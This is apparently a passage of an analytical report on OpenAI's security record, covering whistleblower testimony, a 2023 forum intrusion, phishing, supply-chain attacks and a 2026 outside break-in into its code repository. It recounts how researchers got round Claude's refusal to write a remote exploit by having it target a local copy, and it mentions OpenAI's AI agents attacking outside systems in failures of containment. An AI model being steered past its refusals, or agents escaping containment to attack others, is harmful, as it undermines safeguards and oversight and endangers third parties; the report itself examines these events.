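OpenAI said in November 2026 that the weights are not in its monorepo. That does not rebut Saunders's claim, which was about the protection around the models, wherever the company stored them. The company was also describing its arrangements in 2026, and his knowledge ended in early 2024.

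### How much Saunders could have known

Saunders included himself among the people who could have taken the models, so he probably knew about at least one of the weaknesses in some detail. His written statement does not describe it, and he did not say whether he had tested it, who had discovered it, or how long OpenAI took to fix it after someone reported it. "Hundreds" is probably an estimate based on how many colleagues had the same kind of access.

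An engineer who got past the access controls might still have had trouble stealing the weights of a model such as GPT-4. The files are very large, and the thief would have had to copy them out of OpenAI's systems without setting off an alarm. Saunders did not discuss how closely the company watched for large transfers, and as an alignment researcher he may not have known.

When asked about incentives at AI companies, Saunders offered an explanation for OpenAI's weak security. He told the senators that one of the company's goals was "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt safeguards that would give researchers extra work or slow them down. As a researcher, he could have seen this reluctance himself, but it would have been harder for him to see whether executives had weighed the risk of theft and accepted it or had simply not paid attention.

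He argued that theft would become more dangerous as the models improved. He expected future systems to be able to help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to keep anyone from stealing such systems before it had found out what they could do.

Saunders left by choice, so he had less of a personal grievance than Aschenbrenner, but he did have a political aim. He asked the senators for legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory outside testing and an independent oversight body. Three months earlier, he had signed an open letter calling on AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Evidence that OpenAI could not protect its own models helped the case for regulation.

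However, theft takes up only three sentences of Saunders's statement, which is mostly about the dangers of AGI. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI. He therefore had less reason to exaggerate the security problem than someone whose whole argument depended on it. Theft's minor role in his argument may also be why he gave so few details about it.

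### Why testimony to Congress weighs differently

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, put the witnesses under oath before they spoke. Knowingly making a false statement to Congress about something important is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Aschenbrenner did not face that penalty for what he told Patel, nor did DePue for what he wrote on X. OpenAI's replies to newspapers were not under oath either.

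Anyone who lies about a company in an interview can face a defamation suit. Witnesses at a congressional hearing are generally protected from such suits over what they say there, so the main deterrent to lying is the threat of prosecution. Saunders's written statement is also a fixed official text, so he can't later edit or delete it, and OpenAI can't say that a journalist misquoted him.

The oath does not prevent honest mistakes. Prosecutors rarely charge people with lying to Congress, and they would find it hard to prove that a phrase like "long periods of time" was false. OpenAI's lawyers could not question Saunders at the hearing, as they could have in court, about which weaknesses he meant, when they existed and whom he had told. The senators were also friendly. Blumenthal praised the witnesses' conscience, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, contrasted them with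 executives who had a financial interest in what they said.

Helen Toner, the other witness with inside knowledge of OpenAI, had served on its board until November 2023. When Blumenthal asked her why she thought internal guardrails were fragile, she gave two examples of companies rushing safety checks before a product launch. These have little to do with theft, so they neither supported nor contradicted the claim. She was also careful not to breach her duty of confidentiality to OpenAI.

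Saunders probably did not invent the vulnerabilities, since lying under oath would have meant risking prison for three sentences that his case did not need. The oath is much weaker support for his estimate of how many people could have used them. Aschenbrenner's account is easier to check, because he described a sequence of events and repeated what people had told him, and OpenAI's records could confirm or disprove much of it. But he faced no criminal penalty for slanting the story in his own favour.

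### DePue's post about speed and security

DePue wrote on X that because competition is so tense, the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In his view, they care more about moving fast than about protecting themselves, even from the most dangerous foreign adversaries of the United States. Reuters quoted the post in a report carried by AsiaOne.

Reuters did not give the date of the post or say what prompted it, so it is unclear whether DePue wrote it before or after OpenAI disclosed the recording device in October 2026. If he wrote it afterwards, he already knew that the company had a security problem, and the post is better read as a comment on the news than as a warning.

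His argument was about incentives. If a company adopts controls that slow its research by a tenth, over a year it falls more than a month behind a rival that did not adopt them, and it may lose customers, investors and staff as a result. Each company might prefer that all of them had strong security, but none wants to be the first to slow down.

Competition also gives companies a reason to protect their secrets, because a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on a model loses much of its advantage if a rival copies it. But delay is certain to hurt a company and everyone notices it, while a theft may never happen, or may happen without the company finding out. The company also doesn't bear all the harm from a theft. If a foreign military copies a model for its own use, OpenAI may not lose a single customer, although the United States could be much worse off. A company that considered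 only its own losses would spend too little on preventing theft.

The argument describes the pressure on AI companies convincingly, but "can't" is too strong. If OpenAI did move a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, as one of Reuters' sources said, that must have slowed some other work. DePue could answer that employees had been complaining for years by then. Even so, the move would show that leaders can give up some speed when they decide a threat is serious enough.

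As a researcher, DePue could see how security rules affected his own work and perhaps how managers settled disputes over them. He could not observe executives at other companies in the same way, so his claim about AI leaders in general is mostly inference. He also mentions no particular vulnerability or warning in the passage Reuters quoted, so little of it can be checked.

Reuters did not say why DePue resigned and reported no dispute with the company. A sceptic therefore has less reason to question his motives than Aschenbrenner's, and criticising OpenAI's security could even cost DePue money if he still owns shares in the company. A sceptic might instead point out that he posted his warning on X, which tends to reward short and sweeping claims.

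DePue's post is most useful alongside Saunders's testimony because the two men left more than two years apart and both described a company that put "velocity" ahead of security. DePue may have read the testimony, but he had also worked at OpenAI after Saunders left and could have seen whether its priorities had changed. Aschenbrenner and Saunders also agree, but they were on the same team and may have formed their views together. Any of the three could also be among the five people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, so there may be fewer independent witnesses than there appear to be.

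## Break-ins, data leaks and phishing attempts since 2023

Between early 2023 and May 2026, attackers or software faults put OpenAI's secrets, its customers' data or its employees' accounts at risk at least eight times. By public accounts, an outsider obtained details of OpenAI's technology in only one of these incidents, an early 2023 intrusion into a staff discussion forum that OpenAI did not tell the public about.

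### The intrusion into the staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Almost all of this comes from two people who spoke anonymously to the New York Times for an article of July 4, 2024, which The Star reprinted.

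A competitor may have learned from the discussions which methods OpenAI's researchers were trying. Some staff feared the same kind of loss from the research notes on Slack.

The Times did not report how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted, how much the hacker copied or how OpenAI noticed. The intrusion would reflect much less badly on OpenAI if the hacker had used one stolen password for an afternoon than if the hacker had read the forum for two months.

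SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant", but it assumed the breach was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees. The claim that the hacker got no further presumably comes from OpenAI's own investigation. Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mainly from logs, and if the logs are incomplete, they can't tell whether the hacker never entered a system or entered it without leaving a trace.

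There is little reason to doubt that the intrusion happened, because two OpenAI representatives commented for the Times article and neither disputed it in the remarks the Times printed. The Times was not disinterested, since it had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, as its article disclosed.

### Whether OpenAI should have disclosed it

Executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to Dey and Timsina's (2024) Reuters summary of the Times article. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

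According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for not announcing the theft publicly. American breach-notification laws mostly protect personal information, so they probably did not require the company to disclose the theft of research discussions. An announcement might also have drawn other hackers to the forum before the company had finished securing it. The employees and directors, who could do something about the problem, knew about it.

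The stolen information may not have been very dangerous either. Even in mid-2024, the Times found little evidence that existing AI was a significant risk to national security, and Meta was giving away its AI designs. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm, though it might later speed up a malicious user's work. If that was true of Anthropic's models in 2024, it was probably also true of what OpenAI's staff were discussing a year earlier.

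Critics can answer that the executives' first reason addresses only the risk to customers. If a hacker has taken no customer data, a company has no such risk to report, but how much the stolen technology mattered still depends on who ended up with it.

The second reason relies on a guess about the hacker's identity. Hackers who work for governments often hide who employs them, and a private individual can sell or publish what he has stolen. The FBI might have recognised the intruder's methods or internet addresses from other cases. Without its help, OpenAI had only what it and any consultants it hired could find out.

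A company can also report a crime to the FBI without telling the public, so most of the arguments for public silence don't apply to such a report. Companies do have reasons to hesitate, since an investigation takes staff time and details may come out later in court. But these are matters of convenience, while OpenAI was deciding on its own whether a theft of advanced technology affected the whole country.

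OpenAI's decision not to report the break-in to officials also made it hard for them to take account of the company's weak security when setting policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI development. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* argued that Washington would have to change this approach if weak security at private companies let Beijing steal what it needed.

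On balance, OpenAI's public silence in 2023 was defensible, but the company should have told the FBI. In 2026, it went to the FBI within days of finding the recorder. The cases differ, since a recorder behind a television is obvious evidence of a crime by someone with access to the building. The company was also much more valuable by 2026 and had more to fear from foreign governments.

United Nations University's *The Hidden Threat to AI* praised OpenAI's leadership for informing staff quickly. That speed is hard to confirm because the Times dated the intrusion only to "early" in the year, so the meeting may have followed it by a few days or by three months.

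At the meeting or soon after, some employees began to worry that China could break in as this hacker had, and to question how seriously OpenAI took security. The Times linked Aschenbrenner's memo to the same episode. Anyone who worked at OpenAI in April 2023 therefore knew of the break-in about fifteen months before the public did. For former employees from that period, the recording device was at least the second case of someone gaining access to the company's internal conversations.

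### Two faults in ChatGPT

OpenAI was much more open about a fault that exposed customers' data that same spring. It took ChatGPT offline on March 20, 2023, because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and it published a technical explanation later that week.

OpenAI explained that its servers cached user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. Many users' requests shared the same Redis connections, and each connection returned answers in the order the servers had sent the queries.

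Suppose Anna opens her account page and her request goes to Redis, but she closes the page before the answer comes back. The answer stays in the connection, and Ben, whose request uses that connection next, receives it. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type, and the second user only saw an error. Occasionally it was the type the page expected, and the page displayed the first user's details as if they were the second user's.

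The flaw was in redis-py, a free code library that connects programs to Redis. At 1 a.m. that Monday, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests, and the mix-ups became more frequent.

Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of somebody else's new conversation. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed the payment information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and postal addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. The company thought very few people's details had reached a stranger, because seeing them required opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting a particular subscription page during those hours.

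OpenAI apologised, contacted the affected subscribers and sent a fix to the library's maintainers. It also added checks that data returned by Redis belonged to the user who requested it.

That last measure is the best argument that OpenAI shared the blame, because a more cautious engineer would have assumed that a shared store might sometimes return the wrong person's data and added the check before launch. Still, few companies can examine every line of the free software they use, and a fault like this one could have affected many of them. The missing check is mild evidence that OpenAI was building quickly in early 2023, but it has little to do with whether a spy could steal its research.

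The second fault was in the ChatGPT app for Mac, which stored conversations on users' computers in plain text, where any other program could open them. Apple offers a protection called sandboxing, which keeps apps out of one another's files, and requires it for software in its Mac App Store. OpenAI distributed the app only through its website, so the requirement didn't apply, and it chose not to use sandboxing.

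Pedro José Pereira Vieito, a developer, found that the ChatGPT Mac app stored users' conversations in plain text. He wrote a small program, ChatGPTStealer, to show how easily another app could read them, and he described the problem on X on July 2, 2024. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024), Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge, used the program to read his own conversations. After The Verge contacted OpenAI, the company released an update that encrypted the conversations, and the program stopped working.

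A hacker would have had to get a malicious program onto the victim's computer before reading the conversations, so Morris's claim that hackers could have read them "with no effort" is too strong. But many people install such programs by accident, and ChatGPT conversations can include medical questions, work documents and passwords. No one has reported a theft.

The Mac flaw involved files on customers' computers, while the forum incident was a theft from OpenAI itself. Some coverage treated them as one story, as the flaw became public two days before the Times article about the forum. OpenAI responded quickly to the Mac flaw, but only after someone outside the company had found it and a journalist had asked about it.

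### The SweetSpecter emails

In May 2024 a source that OpenAI called credible told the company that hackers were sending emails with malicious attachments to some of its employees. The emails came from a group that security researchers call SweetSpecter and suspect of operating from China. The group had mostly targeted political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company as one of the group's targets.

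This technique is called spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person or group. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a document listing plausible ChatGPT error messages while the shortcut installed SugarGh0st RAT, a program that lets its operator run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy files.

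The disguise was sensible because a complaint about error messages would not seem strange to employees of a company with a huge number of customers.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The group had also written to some employees' personal accounts, where OpenAI doesn't run the filters. OpenAI says the attempts failed, but its detailed finding covers only the corporate accounts. An employee who opened the attachment on a personal computer also used for work could have given the group a way in, though there is no evidence that this happened.

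OpenAI also learned of the campaign from another organisation's security team. Its filters had blocked the emails, but its staff apparently had not realised that they were part of a coordinated attack by a suspected Chinese group. This often happens with automatic filters, but it means that OpenAI might not have known of the group's interest if nobody had told it.

OpenAI disclosed the attempt on October 9, 2024, about five months after the tip, in a report on misuse of its models. The company had traced the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that the group was probably using to look up software vulnerabilities and improve its scripts. It banned the accounts.

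Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, noted that China's government has repeatedly denied American claims that organisations in the country carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote only of a "suspected" China-based adversary and relied partly on an unnamed source. Still, this is the clearest of the eight cases of probable spies trying to get at OpenAI. The company's defences also worked, at least for its own email system.

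### Mixpanel and the customers' details

In November 2025, a break-in at Mixpanel, a San Francisco firm, exposed OpenAI customers' data. Mixpanel measured how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. The attacker got in with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025). Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day.

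The attacker copied names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers, and details of users' browsers and operating systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the copied data included no conversations, passwords, payment details or API keys (the codes that let a customer's software use OpenAI's models). The company warned customers that criminals could use the information to write convincing phishing messages.

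OpenAI correctly stressed that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but it had given Mixpanel the details that customers had entrusted to it. Companies can often study website use using only account numbers, so Mixpanel may not have needed names and email addresses.

OpenAI first said that the incident affected users of its API, the service for developers. On December 19 it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected, such as people who had sent requests to its help centre. It said it had already notified all of them in the original round of messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them.

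### Attacks through shared software in 2026

OpenAI confirmed two incidents in the spring of 2026 that began with free software from outside the company. In a software supply-chain attack, hackers tamper with code that many companies install. The companies download the malicious version themselves, so the hackers don't have to break into any of them directly.

The first incident began on March 31, when hackers released a malicious version of Axios, a programming library unrelated to the news site of the same name. An automated process that OpenAI used to prepare its Mac apps downloaded and ran this version.

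The process had access to OpenAI's signing certificate, a digital credential that shows a Mac that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could have made a malicious program look like ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on April 10, concludes from the timing and order of the steps that the hackers probably did not get the certificate. The company replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by May 8.

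OpenAI admitted that it had configured the process badly. The process identified one of its components by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by an exact version. It also had no minimum waiting period for new releases. Malicious releases of popular libraries are often discovered within hours or days, so a company can avoid many of them by waiting a few days before installing anything new.

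OpenAI then began introducing such a waiting period and other controls across the company, but had not finished when the next attack came. On May 11, a hacking group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that a coordinated campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

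The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers, which had not yet received the new settings that would have prevented the download. It then got into some of the internal code repositories the two employees could open and stole what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material", meaning things like passwords and access keys. The company found no theft of other information or code, no later use of the stolen credentials and no harm to customer data.

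These repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android apps, apparently including the Mac certificate it had issued weeks earlier. OpenAI had to replace them all, and Mac users had to update again by June 12.

Of the known attacks, this one is closest to what Reuters' sources worried about. The malware could open anything the two employees could, so the damage depended partly on how widely OpenAI had shared its code among its staff. The company's account is fairly reassuring on this point because it describes "a limited subset" of repositories. But certificates that authenticate every OpenAI app are among the last things a company should keep where malware on an employee's computer can reach them.

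The delay is harder to judge. OpenAI had chosen the right remedy after the Axios attack and was installing it in stages, which is normal because a faulty setting sent to every computer at once can stop a company from working. But six weeks passed between the two attacks, and a company that put security first might have protected employees with access to signing certificates in the first week.

A third incident that spring may have exposed more valuable information, but OpenAI has not confirmed any loss. The start-up Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models, and works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On April 2, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach. The breach came through a malicious version of LiteLLM, another free library. Malicious versions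 were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Mercor's files could reveal how leading companies train their models. The questions a laboratory gives experts, and its standards for grading the answers, show what it is trying to teach its next model. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. If it had, OpenAI lost research secrets without anyone breaking into its own systems, and its rules about who may read the monorepo could not have prevented the loss.

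### Sorting the episodes by what was at risk

| At risk | Episode | Known loss | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrets | Staff forum, early 2023 | Details of OpenAI's technology | Theft by an unidentified hacker |
| Company secrets | Axios, March 2026 | Probably none | Attack on shared software |
| Company secrets | Mercor, spring 2026 | Unconfirmed | Attack on a supplier through shared software |
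| Company secrets and staff accounts | TanStack, May 2026 | Some credentials from code repositories | Attack on shared software |
| Staff accounts | SweetSpecter, found in May 2024 | None, according to OpenAI | Attempted spying |
| Customer data | ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Conversation titles and some payment details | Ordinary software fault |
| Customer data | Mac app, July 2024 | None known | Ordinary software fault |
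| Customer data | Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and account details | Attack on a supplier |

Only the SweetSpecter phishing attempt looks like spying by a foreign state, and that attribution is uncertain. The forum intrusion is relevant to spying whoever carried it out, because a foreign agency might have used the same route. The attacks on shared software hit many companies indiscriminately, which suggests that the hackers were not after OpenAI's research in particular, although they could sell any credentials they stole to someone who was.

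The ChatGPT bug and the Mac flaw matter to customers, but they are poor evidence about espionage, and counting them as OpenAI "breaches" doesn't make the former employees' complaints more credible. The attacks by OpenAI's own AI agents on outside systems in 2026 shouldn't be counted either, because they were failures of containment.

### Why the list gives no breach rate

The count of eight incidents in a little over three years, about one every five months, is a poor measure of how often OpenAI has a serious incident. The eight include an attempt that failed and a fault that nobody is known to have exploited, and at least two of the break-ins happened at other companies. Only two were confirmed thefts from OpenAI's own systems, the forum intrusion and the TanStack credential theft.

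Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attacks it faces either. In a statement carried by AsiaOne, the company said it was heavily targeted but gave no figure. A famous company that faced 10,000 serious attacks and stopped 99.9 percent of them would suffer ten breaches, while an obscure one that faced 20 and stopped 90 percent would suffer only two, despite having far worse defences.

Good security can make the list longer too, because a company that watches its systems closely finds intrusions that a careless one would miss. OpenAI also seems to have become more willing to publish details of incidents. It issued detailed accounts of the Mixpanel, Axios and TanStack incidents, and published the TanStack account two days after the attack. The cluster of entries since late 2025 may reflect more attacks, more openness or both.

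Comparisons with other firms have the same problems. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers, and OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) records that the LiteLLM attack affected thousands of firms. Most of those firms never made the news. The entry also says Anthropic exposed some of its own source code around that time, without a hacker's involvement. Neither that exposure nor OpenAI's eight incidents prove that one company's security is worse than the other's.

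The public record is probably least complete for thefts of research secrets, which worried OpenAI's staff most. When a company loses personal data, the law often requires it to tell the people affected, and some of them tell reporters. A private company usually has no duty to disclose the theft of research secrets, and its customers have no way of noticing it. The public knows about the forum intrusion only because two people talked to a newspaper, and about the September 2026 entry into OpenAI's systems because the researchers who got in wanted the company to fix the problem.

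## What outside security researchers reached in July 2026

In mid-September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, published an account of how they got into OpenAI's internal code repository. They did it in late July, in under 72 hours, by taking over an employee's account. They stole nothing, and OpenAI paid them for reporting one of the two flaws they had used.

This case is firmer evidence about OpenAI's defences than former employees' memories, because the researchers left a record in the company's own systems. OpenAI could have checked that record and said so if the researchers had exaggerated.

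### From the help forum to the monorepo

Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini began looking for weaknesses at companies that build advanced AI models a few months before they published their findings, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). On July 23 they turned to OpenAI's community forum, where customers go for help. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum might reach other OpenAI services through that login, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026).

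OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a program many organisations use for online discussions. Discourse relied on a free image-processing library with a flaw that let an attacker take control of the server using a specially prepared picture. The library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix, according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). On July 25 the researchers used the flaw to take over the forum.

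That alone would not have exposed any of OpenAI's code. The second flaw was in OpenAI's own single sign-on system, which lets people use one account for several services. From the forum, the researchers could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, without those people clicking on anything. They could also use those accounts on Codex, OpenAI's AI coding tool. Some of the forum's users were OpenAI employees.

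One employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before accepting. The change was harmless, and it went into the same monorepo that Reuters' sources described in November. The researchers then stopped, without reading any source code or testing how much further they could go.

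The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers took control of more than one employee account, while Bradbury mentions one. These reports can both be right if only one of the accounts led to the code. Deutscher dates the events to June, but Plumb and The Express Tribune put them in July.

Hacktron also wrote that "the scope of what we could theoretically access was huge", and listed GitHub, Slack and emails. The researchers demonstrated access only to GitHub. What an intruder could reach depended on which services each employee had connected to ChatGPT or Codex.

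### How much Claude contributed

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 helped the researchers find the flaw in the image library but could not turn it into a reliable attack. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight. Opus 5 at first refused to write an attack on a remote server, so they had it work on a copy of the forum that they controlled. The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI in total, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026).

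Some commentators thought the headlines gave Claude too much credit. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argued that people chose the target and got in through a login system that OpenAI had left insecure. Trent is right about the login system, because without that flaw the researchers would have controlled a help forum and little else. He is too harsh about the missing fix, since by his own account the library's developers had not labelled it as a security fix, and a company could easily have overlooked it.

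Claude's help makes it more urgent for companies to install fixes. Once a fix is public, anyone can study it to find the flaw in the old version. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take skilled people a good deal of time, which gave slower companies a chance to install the fix first. In this case, the last and hardest part of that work took one night.

Hacktron's staff page, *Team*, credits Pedhapati with finding critical flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and Jaiswal with breaking into servers at Meta and Apple under those companies' bug bounty programs. The episode therefore doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same.

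### OpenAI's fix and the $6,500 reward

The researchers told OpenAI about the login flaw roughly three hours after they took over the forum. OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after that first report. July 25 was a Saturday, so its security staff did this over a weekend.

According to Deutscher, the researchers took over the employee's account only after they had made their first report. They then added their findings to the report. Taking over the account was debatable, since OpenAI already knew about the flaw and the employee had not agreed to take part in a test. But a report about forum logins might have looked minor to a busy security team, and a pull request in the company's main code repository made clear how serious the flaw was.

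On September 1 OpenAI paid the team $6,500 through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because testing the forum software was outside the bounty's rules. In that statement OpenAI distanced itself from the attack on the forum, but not from the use of its employee's account.

The payment was small given what the researchers had reached. OpenAI had raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Hacktron says Meta paid $115,000 and Apple paid $50,000 for Jaiswal's earlier findings.

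OpenAI can defend the $6,500 reward because it was paying only for the login flaw, which an attacker could not have used in this way without first taking over the forum. But attackers combine flaws in different companies' software, so a company that prices each flaw separately will underpay for the most damaging combinations. A criminal buyer would probably have offered far more for a way into OpenAI's code. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top reward again in November, to nearly $172,000.

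In the statements that news outlets quoted, OpenAI did not dispute that the researchers had reached its internal code. The company did not answer Plumb's request for comment, and The Hacker News noted that it had not publicly described the login flaw. On November 6 it announced that Hacktron would help test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI would be unlikely to hire researchers it thought had invented a break-in. Hacktron already had a commercial interest in a dramatic story, and the arrangement also gives it a reason to be less critical of OpenAI in future.

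### Researchers who say OpenAI dismissed their reports

Other outsiders have described a less responsive company. The Straits Times reprinted the New York Times article of September 29 under an AI-generated summary. According to the summary, independent researchers found multiple security flaws at OpenAI, which "were initially dismissed", and the company now claims to act promptly on reported issues. An automatic summary is weak evidence for a serious charge because it can reduce several different cases to one phrase.

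One researcher, Adam Uzonyi, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He reported that ChatGPT had shown him other people's personal and health information. In *URGENT*, his summary of the case on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) complains of a "triage failure", meaning that whoever first sorted the reports by seriousness misjudged his. The reports were "reopened" and eventually received the highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward. Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed.

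Uzonyi also points to a problem specific to chatbots. If ChatGPT produces a stranger's name and medical history, the details may come from another customer's conversation, or the model may have made them up, and a screenshot looks the same either way. A reviewer who sees many reports of invented "leaks" will eventually close a real one. That makes the first decision easier to understand, but it also means that a company needs to check such details against its own records before closing a report. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff or Bugcrowd's made the decision.

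Apart from the Hacktron case, the best support for OpenAI's reply is its handling of an earlier flaw in Codex, which could have let an attacker steal the credentials that connect the tool to a user's code on GitHub. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the flaw on December 16, 2025, issued a first fix within a week and made further improvements by late January. OpenAI rated the flaw critical.

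These cases fit a common pattern in which a company sometimes fails to recognise that a report is serious but responds quickly once it does. Hacktron's evidence was a pull request, while Uzonyi's was text from a chatbot. Three cases are too few to show how often OpenAI gets the first decision wrong, especially since researchers whose reports went smoothly have little reason to contact a newspaper.

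The Codex flaw also counts slightly against OpenAI. Seven months before Hacktron's test, the company learned that an attacker might get from Codex to private code on GitHub. Hacktron used a different weakness, so the earlier fix could not have blocked it, but OpenAI already had reason to limit what an employee's Codex account could reach.

### What one successful test can prove

The test proves that an outsider could get from a public forum to OpenAI's internal code on one weekend in July 2026. OpenAI closed that route within a day. It is unclear how long the route had been open, because it required both an unpatched image library and a login flaw. The fix for the library had existed for about a year, so the forum may have been vulnerable for all of that time, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when the login flaw appeared.

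The test also doesn't show that anyone hostile used the same route. Spies or thieves who found it would have kept quiet. OpenAI could search its login records for other suspicious use of forum accounts, but someone who takes over a real account can look much like its owner.

It is also uncertain how much an intruder could have taken. Opening a pull request shows that the account had access to the repository, but not that anyone using it could copy everything unnoticed. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, as Plumb notes, so the employee's account could probably have read a great deal. A large download might still have set off an alarm, but the researchers did not try one.

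The researchers also reported themselves after about three hours. A longer test could have shown whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch an intruder who was trying to stay hidden, which matters at least as much as whether the intruder can get in. Companies sometimes hire testers to hide for weeks to find this out.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable the leading AI laboratories are. They may be vulnerable, but one successful attack on one company is weak evidence of that. Researchers usually publish the attacks that worked, so readers don't learn how many failed at OpenAI or its rivals. The image flaw also affected dozens of other major online services, so only the login flaw reflects on OpenAI in particular.

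### Comparison with the anonymous claims about code access

| Claim by Reuters' sources | What Hacktron's test adds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps most of its code in a monorepo | Confirms that the monorepo exists, but not how much of the code it holds |
| Anybody with access to the code can see unrelated projects | Makes this more likely, though the researchers did not look |
| Outsiders could obtain sensitive information fairly easily | Shows that skilled outsiders could reach the place where some of it may be |
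| Staff warned leaders for years | Nothing |

The test most strongly supports the sources' claim that broad access is dangerous, because it showed that an outsider could take over an employee's account and gain that employee's permissions.

The published reports do not identify the account holder's job, so it is unclear how much this tells us about OpenAI's access rules. Any company would have given access to an engineer who worked on the monorepo every day. But if the employee's main job was answering customers' questions on the forum, OpenAI was sharing its code very widely.

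The test also doesn't show what the monorepo contains. According to Deutscher, people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said it holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", and The Express Tribune describes it as holding the core code for all the company's AI systems. OpenAI told Reuters that it disagrees. The researchers could have checked by opening a few files, but that would have meant reading any secrets in them.

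Hacktron published its account about seven weeks before the Reuters report appeared, so Reuters' sources may have known about the break-in when they described the monorepo. That knowledge could have sharpened their memories of old complaints. Hacktron's evidence is independent of the former employees' accounts, because its researchers reached the monorepo more than three months before Reuters published them.

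## Internal warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems

Most of the internal warnings described so far come from people's memories, but The New York Times saw some in writing. On September 29, 2026, it reported on e-mails that two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the company's AI agents attacked outside systems that summer. The e-mails were about containment, which means keeping AI models inside their test environments, rather than about spies or thieves.

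### The e-mails and the executives' answer

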